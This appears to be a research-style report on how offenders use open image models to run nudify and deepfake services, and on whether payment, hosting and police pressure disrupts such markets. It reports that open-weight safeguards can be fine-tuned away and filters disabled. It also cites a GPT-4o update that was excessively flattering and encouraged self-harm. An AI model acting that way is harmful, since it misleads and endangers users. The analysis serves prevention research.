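# How criminal markets adopt open generative models for image-based exploitation

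## Crime scripts, open models and how abuse becomes a service

Image-based sexual abuse is making or sharing sexual images of a person without their consent, or threatening to share them. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6 percent had experienced it in their lifetime. Until recently, an offender needed either a real intimate image or considerable skill with photo-editing software. Generative image models, which produce pictures from a written description or another picture, have removed that need. An offender can now use an ordinary photograph from social media to create synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person that software has made or altered without that person's consent. Sexual images of a child are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether a camera or a model produced them.

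A nudify service is a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image, usually for payment. Its operator needs a model, a host, customers and a way to take payment. Other people and companies supply each of these, so each is a point where someone could disrupt the service. Criminologists use crime scripts to find such points.

### Crime scripts

A crime script is a step-by-step account of how offenders commit an offence, which analysts use to find where someone could stop it. Derek Cornish, then at the London School of Economics, adapted the idea from cognitive science in his 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. Schank and Abelson had proposed in the 1970s that people carry a mental script for familiar situations. The standard example is a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for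 a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Cornish pointed out that a subway mugging can also be described as a sequence of steps.

Cornish's "universal script" divides a crime into scenes for the analyst to fill in. The offender prepares, often somewhere else, then enters the setting and waits for the right conditions or creates them. The offender then takes the steps needed to commit the act, carries it out, deals with the consequences and gets away. Each scene has its own actors, tools and locations, and any of them may offer an intervention point, a step or supplier where action could stop or slow the offence.

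The fixed list makes analysts examine scenes they would otherwise miss. Cornish's example was professional car theft, which runs from the theft through concealment and disguise to marketing and disposal. Because police work aims at detection, police knew more about how thieves disguise a stolen car than about how to prevent the theft. The method belongs to situational crime prevention, which tries to make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change the offender's character. This approach can work without anyone identifying the offender.

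Cornish warned against generalizing too early. A measure that stops joyriders may do nothing to stop thieves who steal cars for export, so a script should describe one specific version of a crime, which he called a track. He also observed that offenders, unlike diners, work in a hostile environment, and that their scripts grow mainly by overcoming obstacles. An intervention is one more obstacle, and offenders may respond by moving to another place, supplier or method. This is called displacement, and it is the standing objection to every proposal that a script produces. The most promising targets are therefore chokepoints, which are intervention points that many offenders depend on and cannot easily replace.

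### An image trade before generative AI

Hutchings and Pastrana, in *Understanding eWhoring*, applied the method to a fraud that its practitioners call "eWhoring". The seller poses online as the person in a set of photographs, usually a young woman, and charges customers for pictures, videos or sexual conversation. The woman has usually not agreed to this, and her pictures often come from a pornographic site, a social network or a site that publishes leaked images of former partners.

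The researchers used records from an underground forum with more than 41 million posts, where a board dedicated to this fraud was receiving about 5,000 new posts a month in late 2018. They searched for threads that offered guides, used a classifier to discard those that only asked for help, and kept 297 threads containing 6,519 posts by 2,401 members. They collected only text because downloading the images risked acquiring CSAM. One researcher then sorted the contents into Cornish's nine scenes, and both researchers matched each scene with a possible intervention.

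| Scene | What the seller does | Proposed intervention | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Learns the method from tutorials | Remove tutorials, or spread distrust of them | They may reappear elsewhere, though more scattered |
| Entry | Obtains a pack of images of one person | Share digital fingerprints of known images among platforms | Altered copies may not match |
| Pre-condition | Invents an identity and opens accounts | Verify accounts and close misused ones | The platform pays for the checks but does not bear the harm |
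| Instrumental pre-condition | Finds customers | Detect and remove advertisements | Genuine sex workers may lose theirs |
| Instrumental initiation | Negotiates a price | Warn potential customers | Few organizations have a reason to pay for the warnings |
| Instrumental actualization | Takes payment | Close payment accounts | Sellers change to another means of payment |
| Doing | Sends the images | Detect and block known images | Does not work on end-to-end encrypted platforms |
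| Post-condition | Drops the customer or sells him more | Offer anonymous reporting | Many customers are ashamed, or never learn of the fraud |
| Exit | Converts the takings | Regulate the exchange of gift cards and cryptocurrency | Forums hosted such exchange openly |

Hutchings and Pastrana tested none of these measures, but their script is valuable for what it shows about the supply side. A pack of images cost about $20, and one advertisement offered 200 photographs and four videos at that price. One seller charged customers $20 for 25 pictures, so a single sale could recover the cost of a pack. But as more sellers used the same pictures, platforms and customers came to recognize them, and forum members called such images "saturated". Sellers then wanted new ones, which gave anyone with access to private images a reason to sell them.

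Teaching added to the same demand. Members published free tutorials, apparently to earn reputation points on the forum, and some earned advertising money from the links. Others sold e-books or private tuition. Fraudsters do not normally train their competitors, but the two researchers found an economic explanation, which was that every new seller also bought images. They concluded that people who make money from others' offending probably drive the trade as well as enabling it.

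The script also gives a rough idea of which suppliers matter. Tutorials named 176 websites and applications as sources of customers, 120 of them chatrooms, so closing one would have done a seller little harm. They recommended mainly two payment channels, PayPal and Amazon gift cards, so blocking payments looks much more likely to disrupt sellers. When PayPal tried to close fraudulent accounts, some sellers moved to gift cards, while others kept using PayPal. Having to switch payment methods can still reduce sellers' income. Hutchings and Pastrana cite an evaluation of PayPal closures against sellers of denial-of-service attacks, who moved to Bitcoin and earned less than before.

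Forum data have limitations, as both authors acknowledge. Members had reason to keep their most lucrative methods to themselves, and the study gives a static picture of a changing trade. Nine tutorials suggested blackmailing customers, although the forum apparently banned the subject. This variant is close to financial sextortion, which has its own crime script.

### What court cases show, and whom they leave out

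*Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* (O'Hara and colleagues, 2020) examined offenders whom the police had caught. It used 19 transcripts from the District Court of New Zealand, covering 18 offenders between 2015 and 2018. Seventeen were men, and the study included only current or former partners of the victim. The researchers identified three scripts. In one, the offender already has images that the victim shared or agreed to, and publishes them or threatens to. Another begins with the offender getting into the victim's phone, and the third begins with covert filming.

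These scripts begin in a relationship, often one that is breaking down. O'Hara and colleagues therefore hoped to prevent much of the abuse in the early scenes, through education about abuse and consent, police attention to violent relationships, and better phone security. They judged the offence harder to disrupt once the offender had gone online. Commercial suppliers hardly appear in the scripts, and the closest example is a phone-tracking app that one offender rented for $14.95 a month.

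The contrast with the forum study comes partly from the offences and partly from the evidence. A case reaches court when a victim learns of the images and reports them, and the police can then name a suspect. A stranger or a seller in another country is usually harder to name than a former partner, so scripts built on convictions will tend to underestimate anonymous, commercial and cross-border offending. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that their study documents only prosecutions. The ages of ten offenders were also missing from the records, and the length of the relationship was missing from 11 transcripts. The sample came from a search for cases under a single statute on harmful digital communications.

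Neither team had an agreed procedure to follow, because the field lacks one. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) compares published cybercrime scripts and finds some with as few as three stages, where Cornish had nine. Scholars also count Cornish's stages differently. Hutchings and Pastrana work with nine scenes, while O'Hara and colleagues credit him with eight. Without a common method, it is hard to repeat a scripting study or check that its author drew the script correctly. A crime script is a well-organized conjecture about an offence's weak points, and it still needs testing.

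### Open models and adapters

Hutchings and Pastrana ended by speculating that sellers might one day use photorealistic simulations, which would spare the real people whose photographs the trade exploited. Photorealistic generation arrived within a few years, and offenders used it to make sexual images of real people.

A generative model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can turn a description into a plausible picture. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. By contrast, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) defines an open model as one whose weights anyone can download, then run and alter on a local machine without the developer's oversight.

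In April 2022 OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 behind its own interface. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and could suspend users. In August Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence it could not enforce on people's own computers and a filter for sexual images that users could disable. The model's training data contained pornography and, as later investigations found, some CSAM. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make synthetic intimate imagery of particular people, although researchers did get some explicit pictures out of it. Variants of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such imagery. The two releases differed in training data as well as access, so this is an imperfect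 natural experiment, but it is the closest comparison available between an open and a closed model of the same generation.

Offenders needed more than a general model. To depict one particular person reliably, someone has to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a new set of pictures. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes expensive hardware and produces a second file as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced a cheaper method for language models, which others later applied to images. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers to work alongside them. These numbers form an adapter, a small add-on file that lets an existing model reproduce one person, style or subject.

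The saving is a matter of arithmetic. Weights sit in matrices, that is, tables of numbers, and a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 of them. An unrestricted change to that matrix is another table of a million numbers. LoRA allows only changes that are the product of two thin matrices, one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000. Together they hold

8 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 16,000 numbers,

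or 1.6 percent of the original. The 8 is the rank of the adapter, which limits how many independent directions the change can take. In general an adapter of rank *r* needs *r* × (inputs + outputs) numbers where the full matrix has inputs × outputs, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. The advantage therefore grows with the size of the model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-8 adapter cuts the count from about 16.8 million to 65,536, a factor of 256. Hu and colleagues reported a reduction of up to 10,000 times for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

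Training fewer numbers takes less memory, because common training methods store two running averages for each number they adjust. The adapter file is also small to upload, since it does not contain the base model, which the recipient already has. One base model can therefore work with thousands of adapters made by thousands of strangers, and deleting one adapter does not stop the others from working.

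Releasing a model's weights also reduces its developer's control, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and fine-tune away the safeguards inside it. Nobody sees what users ask for, so nobody can check who they are or suspend them. As modified copies spread, often across borders, it is hard to establish how far a model has travelled or who is accountable for a harmful version. Above all, the developer cannot take the model back. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company reverted to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

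The developer's remaining options come mostly before release, in choosing the training data and building in some resistance to alteration. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning laborious. That aim suits situational prevention well, since extra effort deters some offenders even when it cannot stop a determined one.

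Repositories, the websites that host and distribute models, keep some power over models after release. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that runs from developers to repositories, then to people who modify models, user-facing apps and their users. They call developers and repositories its critical bottlenecks because there are so few of them, but being few is not enough to control access. A repository can make a file hard to find, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded, and its influence lasts only while the file is difficult to get elsewhere.

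Closed models have also been abused. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualized images of women and girls on the social network X, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). On 9 January, X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists soon found that other interfaces to the same model were still available to everyone. If the model had been open, the company could not have restricted access to it at all.

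### From hobbyist to paid service

Commoditization turns a skill into a standard product that unskilled buyers can purchase. Researchers have measured it on darknet markets. There are no comparable figures for synthetic intimate imagery, but its history shows a fairly clear trend toward commoditization.

This abuse began with hobbyists on a Reddit board, who used face-swap software to put celebrities into pornography. Journalists reported on the board in December 2017, and it had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. The software required technical knowledge and the results were uneven, so members spent much of their time helping one another. After the ban, many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, a website with a gallery and a technical forum, where it also became common for people without the skill to pay others to make images to order.

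Someone who commissions an image does not have to learn the tools, but a person still makes it, and that person's time limits the output. With an automated service, the customer uploads a photograph and software returns a sexual image within minutes. Each additional picture costs the operator almost nothing, so the business can grow as fast as it can find customers. These stages overlapped. Ding and colleagues note that a 2019 undressing app already had more than 95,000 active users, three years before Stable Diffusion was released. The app could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

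How much the newer services depend on open models is less certain than the chronology suggests. Kamachee and colleagues describe a decentralized supply chain of open models, modifications and simple interfaces that enabled dozens of nudify applications. Ding and colleagues, however, know of no study of the link between particular models and nudify services, and the operators say only that they use generative AI. The claim that open models power these services is plausible and fits the timing, but outsiders have not confirmed it for most individual services.

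Wyss and colleagues compare the crime script of each offence before and after generative AI, in a position paper based on four constructed scenarios rather than data. A vengeful former partner used to need a recording of the victim, and a voyeur had to be physically nearby. Now both can start with a public photograph. The early stages become shorter or disappear, but the later ones remain: an offender who wants to humiliate someone still has to distribute the image, and an extortionist still has to ask for money. This weakens part of the advice that O'Hara and colleagues drew from their court cases, because locking a phone protects private pictures, but offenders can make synthetic imagery without them.

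Buying from a service, however, adds a scene that the older scripts lacked. The customer deals with an operator, who may hold the uploaded photographs and a record of payment. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs no supplier after the download, but the customer depends on the operator, who in turn depends on web hosts, sign-in providers, advertising platforms, search engines, app stores and payment companies. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind synthetic intimate imagery into 11 categories, most of them provided by ordinary businesses with a legal department and an address. Commoditization therefore brings in buyers who could not have made the images themselves, but it also makes them dependent on companies that a court or regulator can reach.

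American legislators have so far made little use of this. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states on synthetic intimate imagery and found that the great majority target the individuals who make, solicit or share it. Five explicitly address technology companies.

### Baselines, comparisons and displacement

Pressure on a supplier may or may not reduce abuse, and an announcement that a site has closed isn't enough to show that it did. Suppose a payment company cuts off a nudify website and visits fall by 40 percent the following month. To attribute the drop to the cut-off, an analyst needs a baseline, with figures from a long enough period before the cut-off to show whether visits were already falling. The analyst also needs to compare the site with similar ones that kept their payment services, because a change in search rankings or the start of a school holiday could have lowered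 traffic everywhere. If no single site is similar enough, researchers can construct a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected series that estimates what would have happened without the intervention. Finally, they need to check for displacement, meaning that the missing visitors moved to another site instead of stopping.

Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in CyberTipline reports involving generative AI, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline as the American clearing house for such reports. The reports also cover grooming guides and nudify apps, and their number can rise because companies look harder or report more. Visits, downloads and revenue are better measures of a trade, though none of them measures the number of victims.

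Displacement can also bias the comparison. If customers of a closed site move to the comparison sites, traffic there rises and the closure looks more effective than it was. Cornish allowed for the reverse, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where a measure against one crime sometimes reduces others it did not target. If operators of the comparison sites also withdraw out of fear, the gap between the groups narrows and the estimated effect is too low.

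## What closing other illegal online markets achieved

Police, banks and technology companies were closing illegal online businesses long before nudify services existed, and researchers measured what happened after the closures. They studied cases including spam shops, drug markets, websites that sell cyberattacks and a harassment forum. Few of the studies had a comparison group, so most give stronger evidence of what happened after a closure than of what the closure caused.

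### The payment argument

Efforts to fight spam in 2010 consisted mostly of filtering email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined everything a spammer needed to get paid. From August to October 2010, the researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites and sorted them by the business behind each one. Most spammers were advertisers working on commission for an "affiliate program", which ran the shop, took the money and arranged delivery. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and learned which bank had received the payment for 76 of them.

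A card payment passes from the buyer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank has to accept the seller as a customer and is liable if the buyer later disputes the charge, so many banks turn away risky trades. The 76 payments went to 13 acquiring banks. Three of those banks served the shops advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam.

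The argument for targeting banks depended on how hard they were to replace as well as how concentrated they were. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domain names, but a spammer could buy a new name for less than a dollar. Hosting was nearly as easy to replace, with thousands of providers and prices from about $30 a month. Levchenko and colleagues therefore measured the damage from an intervention as the cost of replacing the lost resource plus the revenue lost in the meantime. By that measure, losing a bank did the most damage. Opening an account took days or weeks of checks, and the team could not find a middleman who would provide one in less than five days. The team kept placing orders for four more months, and although many programs changed banks in that time, only one bank appeared that was not already on the list.

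This is the original payment chokepoint argument, that pressure on the few willing banks should hurt sellers more than pressure anywhere else. Levchenko and colleagues doubted that appeals to banks in Azerbaijan or Latvia would work quickly. They proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain kinds of card payment with blacklisted acquiring banks, as American card issuers had already done with some online gambling. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could open new accounts. The researchers did not cut off any sellers, so the 95 percent was an estimate of how much of the trade would lose its payments, at least temporarily, if three banks withdrew.

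### What happened when banks closed accounts

The argument could be tested within a year. Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers in June 2011, and brand owners agreed on a complaints procedure with the card networks. A brand owner bought something from a suspect site, the network traced the acquiring bank, and the bank had to act or risk a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues were already placing test orders with 40 affiliate programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software, for their paper *Priceless* (2012). Over two years, 429 of their 676 orders went through. The researchers also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account stopped appearing in their purchases within 30 days of the complaint.

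To see whether this stopped the sellers, McCoy and colleagues checked what happened when they next ordered from the same program after each account fell out of use.

| Next order from the same program | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Paid through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
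| No further order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another, but it is much less clear from these figures whether they drove sellers out of business. Medicine sellers were no more likely to disappear after a complaint than after losing an account for some other reason. Software sellers were about twice as likely to disappear after a complaint, but that is based on only six accounts out of 16, and the difference could be due to chance.

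The better evidence for the software trade comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's term for counterfeit software, and a week later reported that every such program had closed. The timing complicates this evidence, because one of the four banks the software sellers relied on was caught up in an unrelated Baltic banking crisis that month. But that bank's troubles do not explain why the sellers could not settle payments through another bank, as the medicine sellers did.

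McCoy and colleagues think persistence explains the difference. A large software manufacturer went after all the counterfeit software programs and then after each new bank account they opened, so a bank that took on such a client could expect a complaint within weeks. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and that trade was larger and more profitable. One pharmacy program lost two accounts, opened two more at the same banks, lost those and opened another two at banks in China.

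Even a successful move was expensive. Banks that serve risky sellers commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a seller who loses the account may lose that money as well, in many cases more than $1 million. The test purchase behind the complaint that triggered the loss often cost a few tens of dollars. Sellers also began to vet customers more strictly because they feared undercover buyers, and one advertiser reported that only about a tenth of his orders still went through.

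Under this procedure, only the owner of a brand on sale could complain, a weakness that matters for any later use of it. Two software programs kept their accounts because no other brand owner joined the campaign.

Some sellers offered PayPal or Bitcoin instead, apparently without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) offers a possible explanation, based on the leaked database of vDOS. vDOS was a "booter", a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. The records run from July 2014 to July 2016, a period in which researchers and police disrupted booters' access to PayPal and many booters, including vDOS, switched to Bitcoin. Customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to follow. This fits the fall in booters' income that Hutchings and Pastrana cited, although one firm's database cannot show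 whether the lost customers gave up or found another booter.

More recent experience has been less encouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) reviews studies of financial pressure on problematic websites and finds limited deterrence, because operators usually replace the lost income from other sources, including cryptocurrency. Most buyers in 2012 had probably never used Bitcoin. If more buyers are comfortable with it now, a seller who can no longer take card payments loses less income than when McCoy and colleagues placed their orders.

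### Drug markets after the police came

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through anonymity software. Pseudonymous sellers list mostly drugs, and the site holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The first successful one, Silk Road, opened in February 2011. In October 2013, American authorities shut it down, arrested its operator and confiscated the money it held.

Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated how closing markets affected sales. They repeatedly copied the pages of 35 markets between 2013 and 2015 and analysed 16 of them. Markets do not publish their turnover, but buyers leave feedback, so they counted each piece of feedback as at least one sale and multiplied it by the listed price at the time. They removed some impossibly high prices, which sellers set when they ran out of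 stock instead of deleting the listing. The method worked well where they could check it. An administrator of Silk Road's successor told an undercover agent that monthly sales were $6 million, later corrected to $8 million, which is consistent with the daily figures Soska and Christin had calculated.

Silk Road was turning over about $300,000 a day in mid-2013. After its operator was arrested and the site closed, its sellers moved quickly to two smaller competitors. These replaced most or all of the lost trade but then closed too, one of them apparently to steal its customers' money. By early November, former Silk Road administrators and sellers had opened Silk Road 2.0. In late January 2014, less than four months after the arrest, total sales were far above their earlier level, and they later reached $650,000 a day.

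In November 2014 Operation Onymous, an international police action, took down Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets. Sales fell sharply, and buyers moved to the two largest surviving markets, Agora and Evolution. Within weeks total sales had recovered to more than half their previous level. Soska and Christin see this as resilience but add that they would need data over a longer period to judge the operation, and their usable figures stop in early 2015.

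Those numbers are not enough to conclude that takedowns do not work. Online drug sales were growing fast, so a return to the old level could still leave them below where they would have been without the arrests. The study has no unaffected series from which to estimate that difference. But it also left out several smaller markets, so some of the sales that seem to have disappeared after Onymous may have moved there.

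*Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, cites researchers who think police operations even help the trade by encouraging competition and innovation among offenders and giving the markets free publicity. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (University of Sydney, 2017), written after two further takedowns, found that demand appeared unchanged but that closures, extortion attempts and long-running attacks on servers were straining the markets.

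Theft by hackers or a market's own operators can also disrupt a market. When thieves emptied Silk Road 2.0's accounts in early 2014, its sales dropped steeply until April, while its competitors carried on as before. Customers left a site they no longer trusted but kept buying drugs. Soska and Christin concluded that police might do better to pursue particular sellers. One percent of sellers took in 51.5 percent of the money, and about 70 percent never sold $1,000 worth. They did not test whether arresting the top sellers would reduce total sales.

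### How much of cybercrime was really for sale

If every skill an offender needs is for sale, removing one supplier changes little, because another sells the same thing. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) examined how close cybercrime had come to that state. They listed 13 parts that criminal businesses such as ransomware or card fraud require, and searched eight darknet markets for sellers active between 2011 and 2017. They reasoned that anonymous, one-off sales suit only standard goods, so an offender who needs something custom-made, or a partner to work with over months, will look elsewhere.

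The researchers analysed 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions and put total revenue at $15 million or more. About $8 million of this came from sales to other criminal businesses, roughly 93 percent of it for services and data used to turn crime into cash, chiefly stolen card details. Hosting brought in $1,182 over the whole period. The researchers found nothing for sale for three of the 13 parts, including the customer service that an extortionist needs to guide a confused victim through payment. They concluded that commoditization was "a spottier phenomenon" than people had assumed.

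Individuals buying for themselves spent the other $7 million or so, including $2.6 million on guides, one of the larger categories. Van Wegberg and colleagues do not treat guides as fully commoditized, since the buyer still has to do the work. They also suspect that the most commoditized services, such as booters, mainly serve ordinary people attacking other ordinary people. Nudify services fit that description fairly well, but the study could not have measured them. Van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that services sold by subscription or from their own websites are a poor fit for darknet markets, so their figures underestimate the kind of trade that most resembles paid image abuse.

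Police closures of whole markets had only modest effects on this trade, which kept growing across successive markets. Van Wegberg and colleagues recommend looking for whatever is scarce. The FBI estimated that ransomware took in more than $1 billion in 2016, yet the visible market in its components was tiny. The researchers infer that some components must be hard to buy, and that intervention would be effective against those.

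### A forum that came back at half its size

Hosting companies and network operators can also withdraw their services, and the most sustained attempt to use that power had a mixed result. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organize harassment campaigns, often against transgender or disabled people. On 5 August 2022 a member sent police a false report that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. On 22 August she began a public campaign to get Cloudflare, which protected the forum against denial-of-service attacks, to drop it as a customer. Cloudflare dropped the forum 12 days later. Several other protection and domain companies followed, and then some of the world's largest internet carriers refused to carry its traffic. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and another week in October.

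*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines the 2022 campaign to take the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline. It uses traffic data, the forum's Telegram chats and a complete copy of its public posts, 10.1 million by 59,200 active users over ten years. During the outages, part of the discussion moved to Telegram. After several weeks the campaigners lost interest, and the forum returned to its main address. Posts, threads, active users and traffic all settled at about half their former level. Roughly 87 percent of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed, and newcomers attracted by the publicity became more toxic during their first weeks. This is a before-and-after comparison, but coincidence seems unlikely, because the forum had grown steadily for ten years before activity suddenly halved in the weeks of the outages.

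Earlier pressure had achieved much less. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal all cut the forum off in 2016, and hundreds of hosting providers banned it between 2014 and 2019, without affecting overall activity. Cutting off payments does much less to a forum that people run for reasons other than profit than to a shop. The only earlier interruption of any length came in 2017, when the owner took the site down for 19 days because people were harassing his family. He controlled the software and the data, so he could always rebuild. Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one service provider after another will probably fail unless the authorities also stop the people who maintain the site, by arrest, injunction or some other deterrent.

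The FBI took down groups of booters in 2018 and again in 2022. According to Vu and colleagues, earlier evaluations similarly found that attacks fell significantly but the market recovered rapidly.

### When pressure worked, and a product anyone can copy

The clearest success was against counterfeit software, where three conditions helped. The sellers depended on a small group of banks, losing an account set them back weeks and sometimes a large sum of money, and the complainant kept going after the first round. Where one of these conditions was missing, the trade mostly moved elsewhere. Sites could replace domain names and web hosts too cheaply, medicine sellers faced too few complaints, and the campaign against Kiwi Farms ended while the forum was still running.

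The effect of removing the operator is harder to judge. Silk Road's founder went to prison and his site never returned, yet his former colleagues opened a replacement within about a month. An arrest can end a business that depends on one person's skills or data, but it does less when many others know how to run a similar one and customers are waiting.

An open model weakens several of these conditions. The researchers could name 15 programs selling counterfeit software and watch each of them, but nobody can list everyone who has downloaded a model. A nudify operator who loses a web host can put the same file on another one. The file also doesn't need restocking. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that stolen card details are worthless soon after the first use, whereas a software tool keeps its value. Even if police arrested the maker of a popular model, every downloaded copy would still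 work.

Counterfeit software was also a file that anyone could copy. The complaints to Visa did nothing to the files, but they ruined the sellers, who could not replace their means of charging customers. McCoy and colleagues measured those sales, not how many people went on copying the same programs for free. The equivalent for image abuse would be a campaign that shrinks the paid services but does not affect people who can run a model at home.

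How much abuse that would prevent depends on how many customers would take the extra trouble. Most casual users of Kiwi Farms did not, and neither did most vDOS customers who had been paying through PayPal. Buyers of nudified pictures pay largely to avoid effort, which suggests that many of them would also give up unless another service were just as easy to find.

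## MrDeepFakes and its closure in May 2025

MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a board where hobbyists put celebrities' faces into pornography. Over the next seven years it became the largest open website for synthetic intimate imagery. It closed in the first week of May 2025 after a supplier withdrew its service. Days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to make publishing such imagery a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University then measured what happened on three other sites, using a comparison group, which most studies of earlier closures lacked.

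### A free gallery with a market attached

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of the site in operation. The researchers collected its public pages in October and November 2023, without downloading any images or videos, and counted 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people. Anyone could watch the videos, which had more than 1.5 billion views in total. The site grew slowly until 2021 and rapidly afterwards, and by July 2024 it was among the 10,000 most popular in the world.

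The site also had a forum, much of it for teaching. The section on video-making tools held 4,666 of the 8,198 public threads. Ding and colleagues note that the project page of a popular open-source face-swap program linked to the forum for technical support. Only 82 threads were in the section on Stable Diffusion, so most of the site's videos probably came from older face-swap software. That software was also free to download and alter, but good results took skill, powerful hardware and many pictures of the target, so members who had all of these could sell their work to those who didn't.

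Sellers on MrDeepFakes made their sales mainly by answering requests. Han and colleagues found 830 requests that offered payment and 411 that did not, and the yearly number of requests had more than tripled since 2021. About 95 percent of paid requests got a reply, half of them within 16 hours, compared with 73 percent of free requests, with a typical wait of five days. Some 228 members answered requests, but a handful wrote most of the replies, and one seller replied to 531. More than 90 percent of buyers posted only once, possibly because they had found a seller and continued in private.

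Few people discussed prices in public. Han and colleagues found 58 posts that gave a price, and the average was $87.50 for a video. About a third of the quoted prices were $100 or more. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video, and the highest figure, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a film-effects professional would charge for a scene too difficult for the software. Moderators told buyers to distrust anything under about $50. The researchers conclude that the market had split, with automated apps serving people who wanted something quick and cheap while the forum's sellers offered custom work.

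If all 830 publicly visible paid requests had led to a sale at the average price, sellers would have earned only about $73,000 over the life of the site. The true figure could be several times higher because so much of the dealing was private. Sellers also had other income. The 488 members with "verified" status could sell downloads for $2 to $32, advertise on the forum and skip the moderators' review of their uploads. Visitors bought the site's own tokens with cryptocurrency, and about a third of videos carried links to outside websites, around half of them for payments or subscriptions. Still, most visitors came for the very large free collection.

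Both buyers and uploaders ignored the site's rule that only celebrities could be targets. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95 percent of whom were women. Just over a third were American and 11 percent Korean, and most were actors or musicians. But 271 (14 percent) had far fewer followers than the rules required, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders. The 14 percent figure may be too low, because the researchers did not look up people who appeared less often, or too high, because some women may have deleted their accounts after the videos appeared.

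In a sample of 263 paid requests, 11 percent did not name the target, and two buyers described someone they knew, in one case the buyer's partner. Verified sellers answered both, and the man who had asked for a video of his partner reported receiving it within a week. Moderators left the requests up, perhaps partly because two of the verified sellers were also moderators.

Buyers expressed sexual interest in the target in nearly a quarter of the sampled requests for commissioned videos. A few wanted to humiliate her, and 7 percent presented the video as a contribution to the community. This last group treated sellers as artists and expected other members to enjoy the result. Their requests suggest that some of the trade depended on an audience, which is lost when a site closes.

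MrDeepFakes combined scenes of the crime script that usually happen in different places. An offender could learn the method, find a maker, order a video and publish it without leaving the site. This made the site look like a chokepoint, but it was less of one for established sellers, because a quarter of the video descriptions invited viewers to make contact privately, often by Telegram, Discord or email. Sellers could keep the customers they had there if the site disappeared.

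### The vote and the shutdown

On 28 April 2025 the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Congress Passes Bill Establishing Notice and Takedown Regime*. The Senate had already passed it, and President Trump had said he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepFakes announced that it was shutting down because a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Trump signed the Act on 19 May.

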